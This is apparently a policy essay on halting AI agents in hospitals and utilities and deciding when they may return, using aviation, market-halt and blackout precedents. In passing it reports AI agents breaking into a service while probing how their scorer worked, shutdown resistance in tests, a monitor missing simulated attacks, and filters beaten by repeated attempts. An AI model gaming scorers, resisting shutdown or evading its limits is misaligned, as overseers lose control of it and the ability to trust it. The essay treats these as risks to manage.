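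Randomised experiments outside medicine have found that people perform worse just after losing AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online volunteers solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The researchers' method of excluding weak participants may have widened this gap, and the figures were 71% and 77% in a repeat that fixed the problem. People who had mostly asked for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this does not prove that hints protect skill.

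The volunteers had used the chatbot for only about ten minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. They are better evidence about the first hour of a halt than about the effects of using an agent for ten years.

Staff who learned the job with AI may be the larger worry. An experienced dispatcher can probably recover an old skill fairly quickly, but a recent recruit would have to learn it for the first time. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, and the others averaged 67%.

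### A company that switched its automation off

Companies often withdraw automated systems, but researchers have rarely studied how staff cope afterwards. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish company that had used conventional software for over a decade to calculate depreciation on its clients' assets and fill in tax forms. In 2015 the company moved to a system that left most of this work to people.

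The accountants could not ask for the missing functions because they had not known the old software performed them. Somebody left one of these functions out of the new system as a "luxury feature", but it was a required accounting step, and at least a year passed before anyone noticed it was missing. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and another had never learned because she started this kind of accounting after the company adopted the software.

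They recovered by copying the old forms into spreadsheets, looking up past cases in the old software, writing manuals, taking courses and paying the former supplier for advice. In a national halt, that supplier's other customers would all be asking for help at the same time.

Only three employees had used both systems, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. As a simple precaution, the utility could still log everything its agent does over a few weeks and mark the tasks that no written procedure covers. Asking staff whether they could manage without the agent is less reliable. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study from accounting, concludes that workers and managers may both be unaware that skills have been lost, which is one reason to hold drills.

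### Hospitals working on paper

Ransomware attacks on hospitals offer the best evidence of the harm that suddenly falling back to manual work can do. Ransomware locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays, and staff often go back to paper. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the study found that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when the attack began. If three in every hundred such patients would normally have died, about four did.

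Slower care and mistakes are both plausible reasons. *Cybersecurity in Healthcare*, a review of published cases, lists postponed operations, patient transfers and the risk of errors when staff dispense medicines by hand from paper records. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* includes newborns, surgical patients and people with cancer who depend on transfusions among those most at risk.

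An attack on one hospital can also harm patients at others nearby. The same review cites a study of hospitals near an attacked hospital, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The size of the drop is uncertain because a single attack probably involves few such patients. A drop is plausible, though, because diverted ambulances bring extra patients to nearby hospitals.

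A fault shared by many hospitals can leave patients with fewer places to go. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after CrowdStrike, a security company, issued a faulty update in July 2024. The study measured disruptions to computer services rather than harm to patients, but a city cannot divert ambulances as easily when a third of its hospitals are disrupted as when only one is.

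Halting AI agents should usually do less damage than a ransomware attack, because nurses could still open patient records and officials might be able to give some warning. The ransomware figures are closer to a worst case. A hospital would approach that case if its agents had become the only practical way to find a record or order a medicine.

### A staffing sum

Suppose the utility's agent handles 200 reports an hour during a storm. Of these, 20 are dangerous (such as a fallen line or a hospital without power), 50 are urgent, and 130 are routine. Six dispatchers are on duty, and each could once handle a report in five minutes. At that rate they would handle 72 reports an hour, just enough to cover the 70 that are dangerous or urgent, but three things reduce their capacity.

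The dispatchers are out of practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 11% fewer items a minute alone than people who had not (3.42 against 3.86). This figure is only a rough allowance for the dispatchers' lost speed, because dispatching differs from solving puzzles and the participants chose whether to ask for help, so AI may not have caused all of the difference. In the same study, people's output with AI overstated what they could do without it, so the utility should time its dispatchers with the agent switched off.

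Before the halt, the agent also sorted the reports. If a person needs 30 seconds to read and rank each one, 200 reports an hour take 100 minutes of staff time. In the first hour, each dispatcher also needs perhaps 20 minutes to find out where the crews are.

| Running total | Reports handled in an hour | Dangerous (of 20) | Urgent (of 50) | Routine (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dispatchers at full speed | 72 | 20 | 50 | 2 |
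| Working 11% slower | 64 | 20 | 44 | 0 |
| Also sorting every report | 46 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Also learning the situation, in the first hour | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Six dispatchers can handle every dangerous report from the start if they take those first. With five, about two dangerous reports would have to wait in the first hour. Handling all 200 reports would take 21 dispatchers, which no utility is likely to keep on a night shift.

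A simple software filter that flagged words such as "wire" or "hospital" could take over the sorting and raise the hourly total from 46 to 64, as much as adding nearly two dispatchers would. It would miss a caller who described a fallen line in other words, so somebody should still skim whatever it doesn't flag.

### What continuity rules require

Existing rules require organisations to plan for emergencies, but not specifically for the loss of AI. Perez examined the main US examples in three sectors. In health, the security rule under HIPAA, the medical privacy law, requires an emergency operation plan, mainly to protect electronic patient records. In finance, the handbook for bank examiners covers business continuity. In electricity, two NERC standards cover responding to cyber incidents and recovering the computer systems that run the grid.

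None of these rules requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI, and Perez found that the AI laws do not either. The EU AI Act says only that providers "may" achieve robustness through backup, which "may" include fail-safe plans. A hospital could therefore satisfy its regulator with a plan in which one AI agent backs up another.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the public a duty to maintain a minimum level of essential services during an AI interruption. Each sector's rules would define that minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Continuity rules already set recovery objectives short of normal service, so regulators would be extending a familiar method. Perez also proposes that organisations keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. The authority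 that orders a halt would also need a fallback plan, since it may depend on the systems it is about to stop.

"Enough to triage patients" is still too vague for an inspector to check. The utility's minimum could require dispatchers to act within the first hour on every report of a fallen line or a hospital without power, and to be able to keep this up for three days. Six dispatchers could handle the first hour, but three days would take at least three teams of six working eight-hour shifts.

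### Whether dependence would prevent a halt

If hospitals and utilities could not function without AI agents, officials might not dare to order a halt. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Considering that risk is sensible for a single decision, but it also makes the most widely used model the hardest to stop.

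In the earlier threshold example, halting one model cost $60 million and avoided $1.8 billion of damage if an attack was coming, so a halt was worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above 3.3%. If users had no fallback and the cost rose to $900 million, the threshold would be 50%. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 20% would then be right not to halt the model, which would leave the country exposed to the full risk. With the fallback in place, the same halt would have an expected net benefit of $300 million. If a warning like that came once in 20 years, keeping the fallback ready would be worth about $15 million a year, before counting its use in ordinary outages.

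Keeping people and old systems ready also has drawbacks, and some of them fall on the public. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and in 31.9% before they had it. If they did one colonoscopy in ten without AI to stay in practice, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per thousand. The software made no measurable difference for experienced doctors, so practicing without it would have little effect on their patients. Where AI clearly improves the work, staff can practice on past cases or simulators instead. Someone also has to keep fixing security flaws in the old software.

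For most services, preparing to run at the minimum level is therefore much better value than preparing to run at full capacity. The utility would waste money by keeping 21 dispatchers in case its agent stopped. Six who practice regularly could handle the dangerous reports, so officials could halt the agent without leaving a live wire unattended in the street.

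## Deciding when agents may return to service

Even if the fallback works, the utility's customers and managers will soon want the scheduling agent back. Returning it to service is a separate decision from halting it, with its own evidence, conditions and responsible official. AI law offers little help, since none of the 40 instruments Perez surveyed fully sets out when operation may resume. In June, Anthropic and US officials had to negotiate the conditions for Fable 5's return while the model was switched off. Aviation regulators and stock exchanges have more experience with resuming operations, and a plan for AI could avoid some of their mistakes.

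### A closure with no rule for reopening

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash into some of the world's busiest airspace. Ash can shut down jet engines, and international guidance was to avoid it "regardless of ash concentration", according to *A history of ash and aviation*, a chronology by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Aircraft could normally fly around an ash cloud, but this one covered much of Europe. More than 20 countries closed their airspace. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, grounding up to 10 million passengers.

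The guidance gave regulators no way to reopen airspace while any ash remained. On April 16, the day after British airspace closed, the CAA began conference calls with almost 100 organisations to ask whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash. Over the weekend, crews flew commercial jets without passengers behind an aircraft carrying instruments. Engineers checked the engines before and after each flight for damage that matched the density of the ash, according to the CAA. Engine manufacturers asked for more data, and by Monday, April 19, they had not all agreed to a new limit. Airlines were losing a lot of money by then, and many called the closure unnecessary, according to ScienceNordic's *Air-traffic shutdown justified* (2011).

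The CAA's board held an emergency meeting at 5:30 pm on Tuesday. It set a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic meter of air, and the airspace reopened at 10 pm. Airlines had to inspect engines and airframes between flights. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the limit.

Commercial pressure may have hurried the decision, given that the manufacturers had disagreed a day earlier. But the CAA had measurements and engine inspections that nobody had on April 15. A few days of test flights could reveal only rapid damage, so requiring further inspections made sense. The limit also gave the CAA a clear reason to close airspace again. When ash exceeded it in early May, airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but not across the whole country.

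Later research supported the closure more clearly than the ash limit. Scientists who collected ash within hours of the eruption found sharp, abrasive particles, and their team leader, Susan Stipp, told Science News (2011) that the authorities "made the right decision". The particles' shape doesn't show how much ash an engine can safely take in. FlightGlobal reports that British and Irish authorities later doubled the limit and required each airline to assess the risk to its own fleet. The 2011 Grímsvötn eruption was more powerful but caused less disruption. According to *Grímsvötn 2011 (Part 2)*, on the geology blog All-geo, the old rule would have closed London's airports a second time.

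Officials could have done much of this work before the eruption. The British government dropped the threat from its assessment of major risks in 2009 despite a warning, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*. MPs complained that officials often sought scientific advice only after an emergency had begun, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011).

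A rule that AI agents must be free of faults would create the same problem as the ash guidance, because no agent could meet it. While the agents are still running, regulators should instead agree on a tolerable error rate for each use.

### Repairing the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX stayed on the ground far longer because regulators had to find and repair a fault in the aircraft itself. MCAS, a function in its flight-control software, relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it too high relative to the oncoming air. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

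After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and, as an interim measure, ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure if the problem occurred. The second crash came four months later. The FAA (2020) then required Boeing to ensure that safety after any foreseeable failure of this system no longer depended on how quickly the crew reacted. Anyone who plans to bring back an agent under human supervision should likewise check that safety doesn't depend on the supervisor reacting quickly. For example, a dispatcher is a safeguard with ten minutes to reject a booking, but not with three seconds.

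More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. They identified seven issues, including a very rare computer failure that had played no part in either crash. Boeing also had to separate some wires to comply with a safety rule. The FAA made every finding of compliance itself, although US rules let it delegate some of this work to a manufacturer's staff. It also had the repairs reviewed by experts who had not worked on the original approval.

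On November 18, 2020, FAA head Steve Dickson signed the order ending the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX. Before returning an aircraft to service, airlines still had to install the changes, test both of its sensors and train their pilots. FAA inspectors reviewed each newly built aircraft in person, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). American Airlines planned to resume flights by late December, and United and Southwest early the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

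The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took ten weeks longer and attached different conditions. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains much of why. When EASA first approved the aircraft, it concentrated on features that others had highlighted as new, and nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS. Before clearing it to return, EASA examined the whole flight-control system and drew its own conclusions.

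EASA banned certain high-precision approaches because its simulator tests raised doubts about whether the aircraft could fly them after a sensor failure, and Boeing had never run suitable tests. It also required a flight without passengers before each aircraft's first commercial service, and a study of the cockpit alerts within 12 months. The core repair was the same in Europe and the United States. AI regulators in different countries could likewise accept the same repaired model with different permissions, so a company that works in several countries needs to be able to set its agents' permissions separately in each.

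### Halts that set off more halts

Stock exchanges have tried the opposite approach, restarting trading automatically after a few minutes. In the United States, trading in a share or fund stops for at least five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. On August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and the exchanges imposed 1,278 of these halts, compared with 39 on a typical day. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a New York Stock Exchange paper, found that 1,061 of the halts involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares. Trading in 79 of these products stopped five or more times.

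The trouble arose partly because the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading. A large fund could fall from $100 to $90 before 9:45 am without leaving its band. It then had to rise 11% to recover, but the narrower band allowed only 5%. Trading could halt at $94.50 and, if it resumed at that price, halt again at about $99.20. More than 60% of the day's halts came when prices were rising, so a safeguard against sudden price swings often interrupted the recovery.

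Reopening also left some orders unfilled, because each halt ended with an auction that matched buyers with sellers only within price limits. If sellers outnumbered buyers at the lowest permitted price, the leftover orders could push the price straight back to the edge of its band. Halts in individual shares made it harder to value the funds that held them. Some professional traders withdrew, and with fewer orders in the market, prices moved more easily. One market participant told the NYSE's researchers: "What we need is not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". Such a halt would have lasted until there were enough buyers and sellers.

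Before the rules changed in January 2017, other exchanges could resume trading a paused share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not. Under *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017), they must normally wait for the main exchange, and nobody may trade until a price band is in place. According to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*, the main exchanges also extend the pause if the auction cannot match enough orders, and widen the auction's price limits every five minutes.

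Counting halts is a poor way to judge a reopening rule, because a rule can reduce halts while some of the disruption continues in another form. In July 2016, exchanges began using the previous day's closing price to set the first price band for securities that had no opening trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that these securities then had fewer halts but more long periods in which the best offer to buy or sell lay outside the band, so nobody could accept it.

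The utility's automatic limit stops the agent if it tries to move more than 20 crews in five minutes. The utility could make the same mistake here by restarting the agent on a timer. The agent might legitimately need to move 30 crews to catch up, and the limit would stop it again. A dispatcher should restart the agent only when the cause of the first stop has gone, and should decide beforehand whether the limit needs to change for the first hour.

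### What the decision has to cover

Suppose the utility halted its agent because an update made it misread priority codes. Before the agent returns, someone should answer five questions in writing.

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cause known? | Engineers can reproduce the error, and it disappears when they reverse one change | The errors stopped after a restart |
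| Who tested the fix? | People who did not build it, using the utility's own storm records | The supplier, which sent a summary |
| Which uses return first? | Routine repairs, with a dispatcher approving each booking | Everything, with extra vigilance |
| What would trigger a new halt? | One report of a fallen line ranked as routine | "Serious problems" |
| Who signs? | A named operations manager at the utility, after each supplier has vouched for its own part | A committee |

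The last two answers need the most care. A trigger for a new halt can fail if its data is wrong, as August 24 also showed. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index fell 7.8% that morning, but the published index fell only 5.2%, so the market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all trading at a 7% fall, never tripped. According to an SEC study summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the likely reason is that the index was still using the previous trading day's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE. The utility should therefore check the agent's rankings against the original outage reports, not the agent's own log.

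The trigger also has to be tied to a specific action. Anthropic has promised to monitor reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. This commits the company to a quick response but doesn't set a threshold for withdrawing the model again.

The 737 MAX's return to service is a good model for who should sign off on a restart, because each party approved only what it could check. The FAA approved the design, and the airlines prepared each aircraft. For the scheduling agent, Anthropic can vouch for the model and ServiceNow for the agent program, but only the utility can judge whether the agent is ready to send its crews out. If the government ordered the halt, an official also has to lift the order. Lifting it should allow the utility to restart the agent but not require it to.

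The people who sign have different incentives. The official may wait too long, because the public will blame them for a second accident more readily than for a slow recovery. The utility's manager may want to hurry, because they are paying for extra dispatchers. Requiring both signatures protects against haste but makes delay more likely, so an official who refuses to sign should have to publish the reason by a fixed date.

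### How many clean trials are enough

Testers often report that a repaired system made no errors. What that proves depends on how many times they tried. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on each report with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* reports without an error is:

`(1 − p)ⁿ`

A clean test rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the one for which this expression equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

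`n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3`

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit is:

`p ≈ 3/n`

After 300 clean trials, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. That would take 150 hours at the storm rate of 200 reports an hour, though engineers can replay old reports much faster. If the agent makes one error, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. If engineers change the agent to correct that error, they should start counting again because they are testing a new version.

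Faulty agents usually pass short tests. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 reports would pass a 300-report test about 74% of the time.

The overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Only about one storm report in ten concerns something dangerous, so 30,000 ordinary reports include about 3,000 dangerous ones. Finding no errors would only support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the error rate on dangerous reports. The utility would do better to test mainly with dangerous reports and accept weaker evidence on reports about street lights.

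### Why a clean test can still mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial is an independent example of real use. If engineers replay the same 500 reports 60 times, they get 30,000 results but little more evidence than from running each report once. Repetition also did little to help Anthropic's monitor for dangerous agents, which missed the same half of the simulated attacks on all ten attempts.

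Real work may also include cases that the test left out. Suppose the test reports were all in English, but 5% of real reports are in Spanish and the agent mishandles one in 50 of those. These errors alone would make the overall error rate 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit that 30,000 clean trials seemed to establish.

The average is even less informative when a system is under attack, because attackers look for inputs that make it fail and use them repeatedly. If a filter blocked 99% of attempts and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The rate of over 99% that Anthropic reported for its new classifier may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

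Unlike aircraft, AI agents may respond to the test itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were apparently trying to work out how their scorer operated. If an agent learns what a scorer rewards, a good score may not predict how the agent will behave when it is not being scored. Artificial tests can also exaggerate a danger, as with resistance to shutdown, which was much rarer in realistic situations than in contrived ones.

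The utility can narrow the gap between tests and real use by running the agent in shadow. The agent receives live reports and proposes bookings, but its program has no password for the work-order system, so it can't make them. Dispatchers do the job themselves and compare their decisions with the agent's. This exposes the agent to real languages, typing errors and storms. Shadow running can't show how the agent would react to the results of its own bookings, such as a crew that turns up at the wrong address. For that, the utility needs a limited reopening, much as the CAA needed engine inspections after its test flights.

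### When nobody finds the cause

If engineers cannot explain why the agent went wrong, the utility can keep it switched off, restore an earlier version, or bring it back with narrower permissions.

Keeping the agent off is the safest choice if it could do irreversible harm and the fallback meets the minimum service level. Keeping it off becomes harder as dispatchers tire and routine repairs pile up, so the utility should set a date to review the decision and say what new evidence it hopes to have by then.

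Returning to an earlier version is attractive if the trouble began after an update. Engineers can test whether this would help, even without understanding the fault, by replaying on both versions the reports that the agent mishandled. If the old version handles them correctly and the new one repeatedly fails, the update probably caused the fault. If both fail, going back would not help. Even after a successful replay, restoring the old version carries some risk, because it may lack recent security fixes or no longer work properly with systems that have changed since.

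Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do even when nobody knows the cause of a failure, as long as the limits cover the task that failed. If the agent ranked a fallen line as routine and nobody knows why, ranking should be the last job it gets back, even though dispatchers spend much of their time sorting reports. Until then, it could suggest routes for repairs that dispatchers have already ranked, but not book crews. If checking a route takes 30 seconds, 60 suggestions an hour would take 30 minutes of a dispatcher's time. People who approve hundreds of correct suggestions may stop looking closely, so a supervisor should occasionally insert a wrong one to see whether anyone rejects it.

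Narrower permissions are usually the best of these choices for the scheduling agent, because the utility gets some help back and learns more about the fault. But if the agent tried to get around its limits before the halt, the utility should keep it switched off until engineers can explain what it was doing, because new limits would depend on the same controls it had already tested.

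## The order of restart: how power grids recover from a blackout

An agent that has permission to return to service may still be unable to start. The utility's scheduling agent needs a login, a connection to Claude and an outage system that sends it alerts, and any of these may depend on something else that is not yet running. Grid operators face the same problem after a blackout, because most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. They solve it with a black start, restarting the grid from the few generators that need no outside supply.

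### Starting a grid from nothing

A large coal or gas station depends on electric pumps, fans and valves, and normally powers them from the grid. A nuclear station also needs electricity to cool its fuel after it shuts down. A hydroelectric station needs far less electricity to start, since a battery can run its controls and falling water turns the turbine once staff open a gate. Some gas turbines can also start without the grid, using a diesel engine or batteries.

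From one of these units, operators rebuild the grid outwards:

1. They open circuit breakers across the dead area, so that closing one later won't connect thousands of customers at once.
2. They start the black-start unit and connect it to a nearby substation.
3. They energise a line from there to the next power station. Engineers call this route a cranking path.
4. They connect small blocks of customers along the way, because a generator is hard to keep steady with almost nothing to supply.
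5. The next station uses the incoming power to start its own pumps and fans, and then adds its output. The stations, lines and customers now form an "island", a small grid that balances its own supply and demand.
6. Other teams build islands elsewhere in the same way, and operators join them once they are stable.

Energising the path can go wrong because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry describes this effect in its report on the 2025 blackout. Operators hold the voltage down with special coils or by connecting some demand.

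Adding too much demand at once is also dangerous. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a single generator supplies an island, and its controls let the frequency fall by 5% between no load and full load, which is a common setting. Each new block of customers then lowers the frequency by:

`5% × 50 Hz × (new load ÷ generator capacity)`

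Reconnecting a 5-megawatt (MW) block of demand to a 100 MW generator lowers the frequency by 0.125 Hz, which is harmless. A 50 MW block lowers it by 1.25 Hz, to 48.75 Hz. In Spain, the second stage of automatic disconnection begins at 48.8 Hz, so customers could lose power again almost at once. Portugal's operators began with blocks of about 5 MW in 2025, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC.

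Joining two islands requires precise timing. If one runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, their cycles line up only once every ten seconds. Operators adjust the generators until the frequencies and voltages nearly match, then close the breaker as the cycles line up. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage generators or shut down both islands.

Operators usually reconnect the loads that help the grid recover first. Nuclear stations need outside power for cooling, other stations need it to start, and substations need it for their controls. After that, a block of flats may get power before a factory simply because it is near the restoration path and draws about the right amount of power. Hospitals are a high priority, but most have generators and can wait a few hours if they must.

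### What a restoration plan must contain

North American grid companies have to work out this order in advance. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, the standard known as EOP-005, applies to each transmission operator, a company that runs the high-voltage grid in its area. The operator must write a restoration plan and have its reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, approve it. The plan has to include:

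- each black-start unit, with its location, type and capacity
- the cranking path from each unit to the next, and the switches to operate first
- how nuclear stations will get outside power, and with what priority
- acceptable limits for voltage and frequency during the restoration
- which loads to connect in order to steady the generators
- how to reconnect restored areas, and how to hand control back to the organisation that normally balances supply and demand.

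Operators must keep the plan in both their main and backup control rooms, so they don't depend on a failed network to read it.

A companion standard, NERC's EOP-006, *System Restoration Coordination*, requires the coordinator to have its own plan for the whole region. The plan takes effect when someone uses a black-start unit to re-energise a dead area or when parts of the grid have separated. Individual companies restore their own areas, and the coordinator decides how those areas connect.

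A standard can also require a plan without specifying enough of its contents. FERC (2010), the US energy regulator, recalled that it had declined to act on several proposed standards, including one on restoration, which it called "fill-in-the-blank" standards because they referred to regional criteria that nobody had submitted for approval. A rule that only required AI companies to "restart safely" would have the same defect.

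The contents of a grid restart plan would suit AI agents quite well. A utility could list the systems that can start alone, the route from each one to the next, the checks at every step, and the person who decides when to move on. The grid's coordinator would be harder to copy, because Anthropic, Amazon, ServiceNow and the utility would each restart their own part, and none of them has authority over the order.

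### Restoring Spain and Portugal in 2025

Spain and Portugal lost all their mainland power at 12:33 pm on April 28, 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. High voltage had caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect.

The inquiry's 49 experts came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, and the two who led it were from Austria and Hungary, as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains. ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators. The sequence below comes mainly from the Spanish committee's log, with the completion times for the two transmission grids from Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* (all times are Spanish):

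- At 12:44 pm, power from France reached the Hernani substation in the Basque Country.
- At 1:04 pm, power arrived from Morocco, which went on to supply 100 MW to the south.
- At 1:07 pm, the first Spanish customers got power back, through a 31 MW connection at Irun, near the French border.
- At 2:34 pm, the Moroccan supply cut out, and operators had to restart the southern island.
- By 2:46 pm, every Spanish nuclear station had outside power for its own equipment.
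- At 3:14 pm, the first thermal generating unit connected.
- At 6:36 pm, Spain began sending power to Portugal.
- Between 5:49 and 7:53 pm, operators joined the main Spanish islands.
- At 12:22 am, Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid.
- At 4:00 am, Spain finished restoring its own.
- By 7:00 am, 99.95% of Spanish supply was back.

Power returned slowly at first. Enlit, an energy news service, reported at 7:37 pm that a fifth of demand was back. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that 43% was back at 10 pm, with 421 of Spain's 680 substations working. The committee gives two times, 10:30 and 11:32 pm, for when about half of demand was back. Early work went into starting stations and building paths, which reconnects few customers but makes the later stages possible. Officials restarting AI agents should expect a similar period in which much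 work restores little visible service, and they should warn the public about it.

"Restored" also had several meanings. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at 4:00 am, but local companies were still reconnecting customers, and the state of emergency lasted until 2:36 pm. After the June withdrawal of Fable 5, customers likewise read that the model was back while some routes to it still returned errors.

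### Help from neighboring grids

Spain began its restart with power from France and Morocco and added black-start stations later, while Portugal began with two black-start stations and later got help from Spain, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). An earlier ENTSO-E timeline had credited hydroelectric stations with starting the recovery in both countries.

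French power reached Spain 11 minutes after the collapse, two and a half hours before the first thermal unit connected. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, describes the connections to neighboring grids as "crucial" to the recovery and calls for more. Red Eléctrica has an interest in new lines, but the timings support its assessment.

Portugal would have waited six hours if it had depended on Spain alone. Instead, its operator, REN, restarted the grid using a gas-fired power station at Tapada do Outeiro and a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode, both under contract to start without outside power. The interruption of supply from Morocco that afternoon is another reason for a country to have its own stations that can do this.

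For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a neighboring grid is a working service outside the halt. For example, a utility whose login system had failed could use a partner's if the two had arranged it beforehand. The utility would still want some way to start without the partner, because the partner might be under the same halt order.

### Black starts and messages that failed

The Spanish committee called the restoration exemplary but found several causes of delay. Some stations that were required to start without outside power could not run stably and joined only after power reached them from another island, which slowed the rebuilding of the main grid. The committee's public report does not name these stations. Power Peak Digest's summary of the experts' first report also mentions failed first attempts and lines that repeatedly cut out. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, adds that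 operators had to rebuild some islands.

Local companies normally switch substations remotely, but at several sites the remote controls did not respond even after the power was back and the company had permission to reconnect customers, so crews had to drive there. Some control centers then had trouble reaching their crews, and in at least one case Red Eléctrica's control center had trouble reaching a local company's control center. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the experts' final report also found communication problems involving local grid operators and large users.

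Even some routine automation came back late. Spain's shared system for automatically correcting imbalances between supply and demand restarted at 12:06 am with one company taking part, and three more joined over the next 70 minutes. Limits on wind, solar and some other generation stayed in place until 7:03 am. The operators restored most of the grid's structure by simpler means and added automatic control once the system was stable. This is a good precedent for bringing AI agents back late and a few at a time.

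ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) makes recommendations on restoration that cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. The Spanish committee is more specific. It proposes penalties for stations that fail to start when they should, rules that let newer technologies provide black starts, and compulsory backup communications, such as satellite phones, for operators of essential services. It also wants operators to list all their dependencies on outside companies. The phones are probably the cheapest of these measures and among the most useful, because crews can't safely reconnect anything without hearing from their control center.

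### Repair tools that need the failed system

Facebook ran into a more extreme version of the communication problem on October 4, 2021. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours, and the company's engineers lost the tools they needed to repair them. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the next day how it happened:

1. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centers. It disconnected all of them instead. Software that should have blocked the command had a bug.
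2. Facebook's address servers tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites. They were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centers, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. All of them withdrew at once.
3. Engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network, and the separate network for emergencies was down as well. Many internal repair tools also relied on the missing address servers.
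4. The company sent people to the buildings. Getting in took time because of the security, and the equipment was designed to be hard to alter even for someone standing next to it.

Facebook's servers were intact, but the site stayed down because the tools for repairing the network needed that same network to work. This is a circular dependency, in which two or more systems each need another to be running before they can start. Janardhan still considered the strict security worthwhile because it protected the company every day and slowed recovery only in rare emergencies. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but a hospital or a utility might accept slightly weaker protection in exchange for faster emergency access.

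Grids have circular dependencies of their own. Many black-start units burn natural gas, and some of the equipment that pumps gas through pipelines runs on electricity. RTO Insider's *EOP-005* refers to a report by FERC, NERC and the Texas reliability body on the risk that gas disruptions pose to black-start plans.

### A restart order for the utility's agents

The same kind of loop can form when a company adds an agent to a system that agents need. Suppose the utility has an identity service, software that checks who is logging in and issues the temporary passes that other systems accept. Last year the utility added an AI agent to look for signs of fraud before the service issues each pass. Officials then halt all agents for three days. Staff cancel the agents' credentials, as they should, and by the end every temporary pass has expired. To restart:

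- the identity service needs the fraud-check agent
- the fraud-check agent needs Claude, and a pass from the identity service
- the outage system and the work-order system each need a pass
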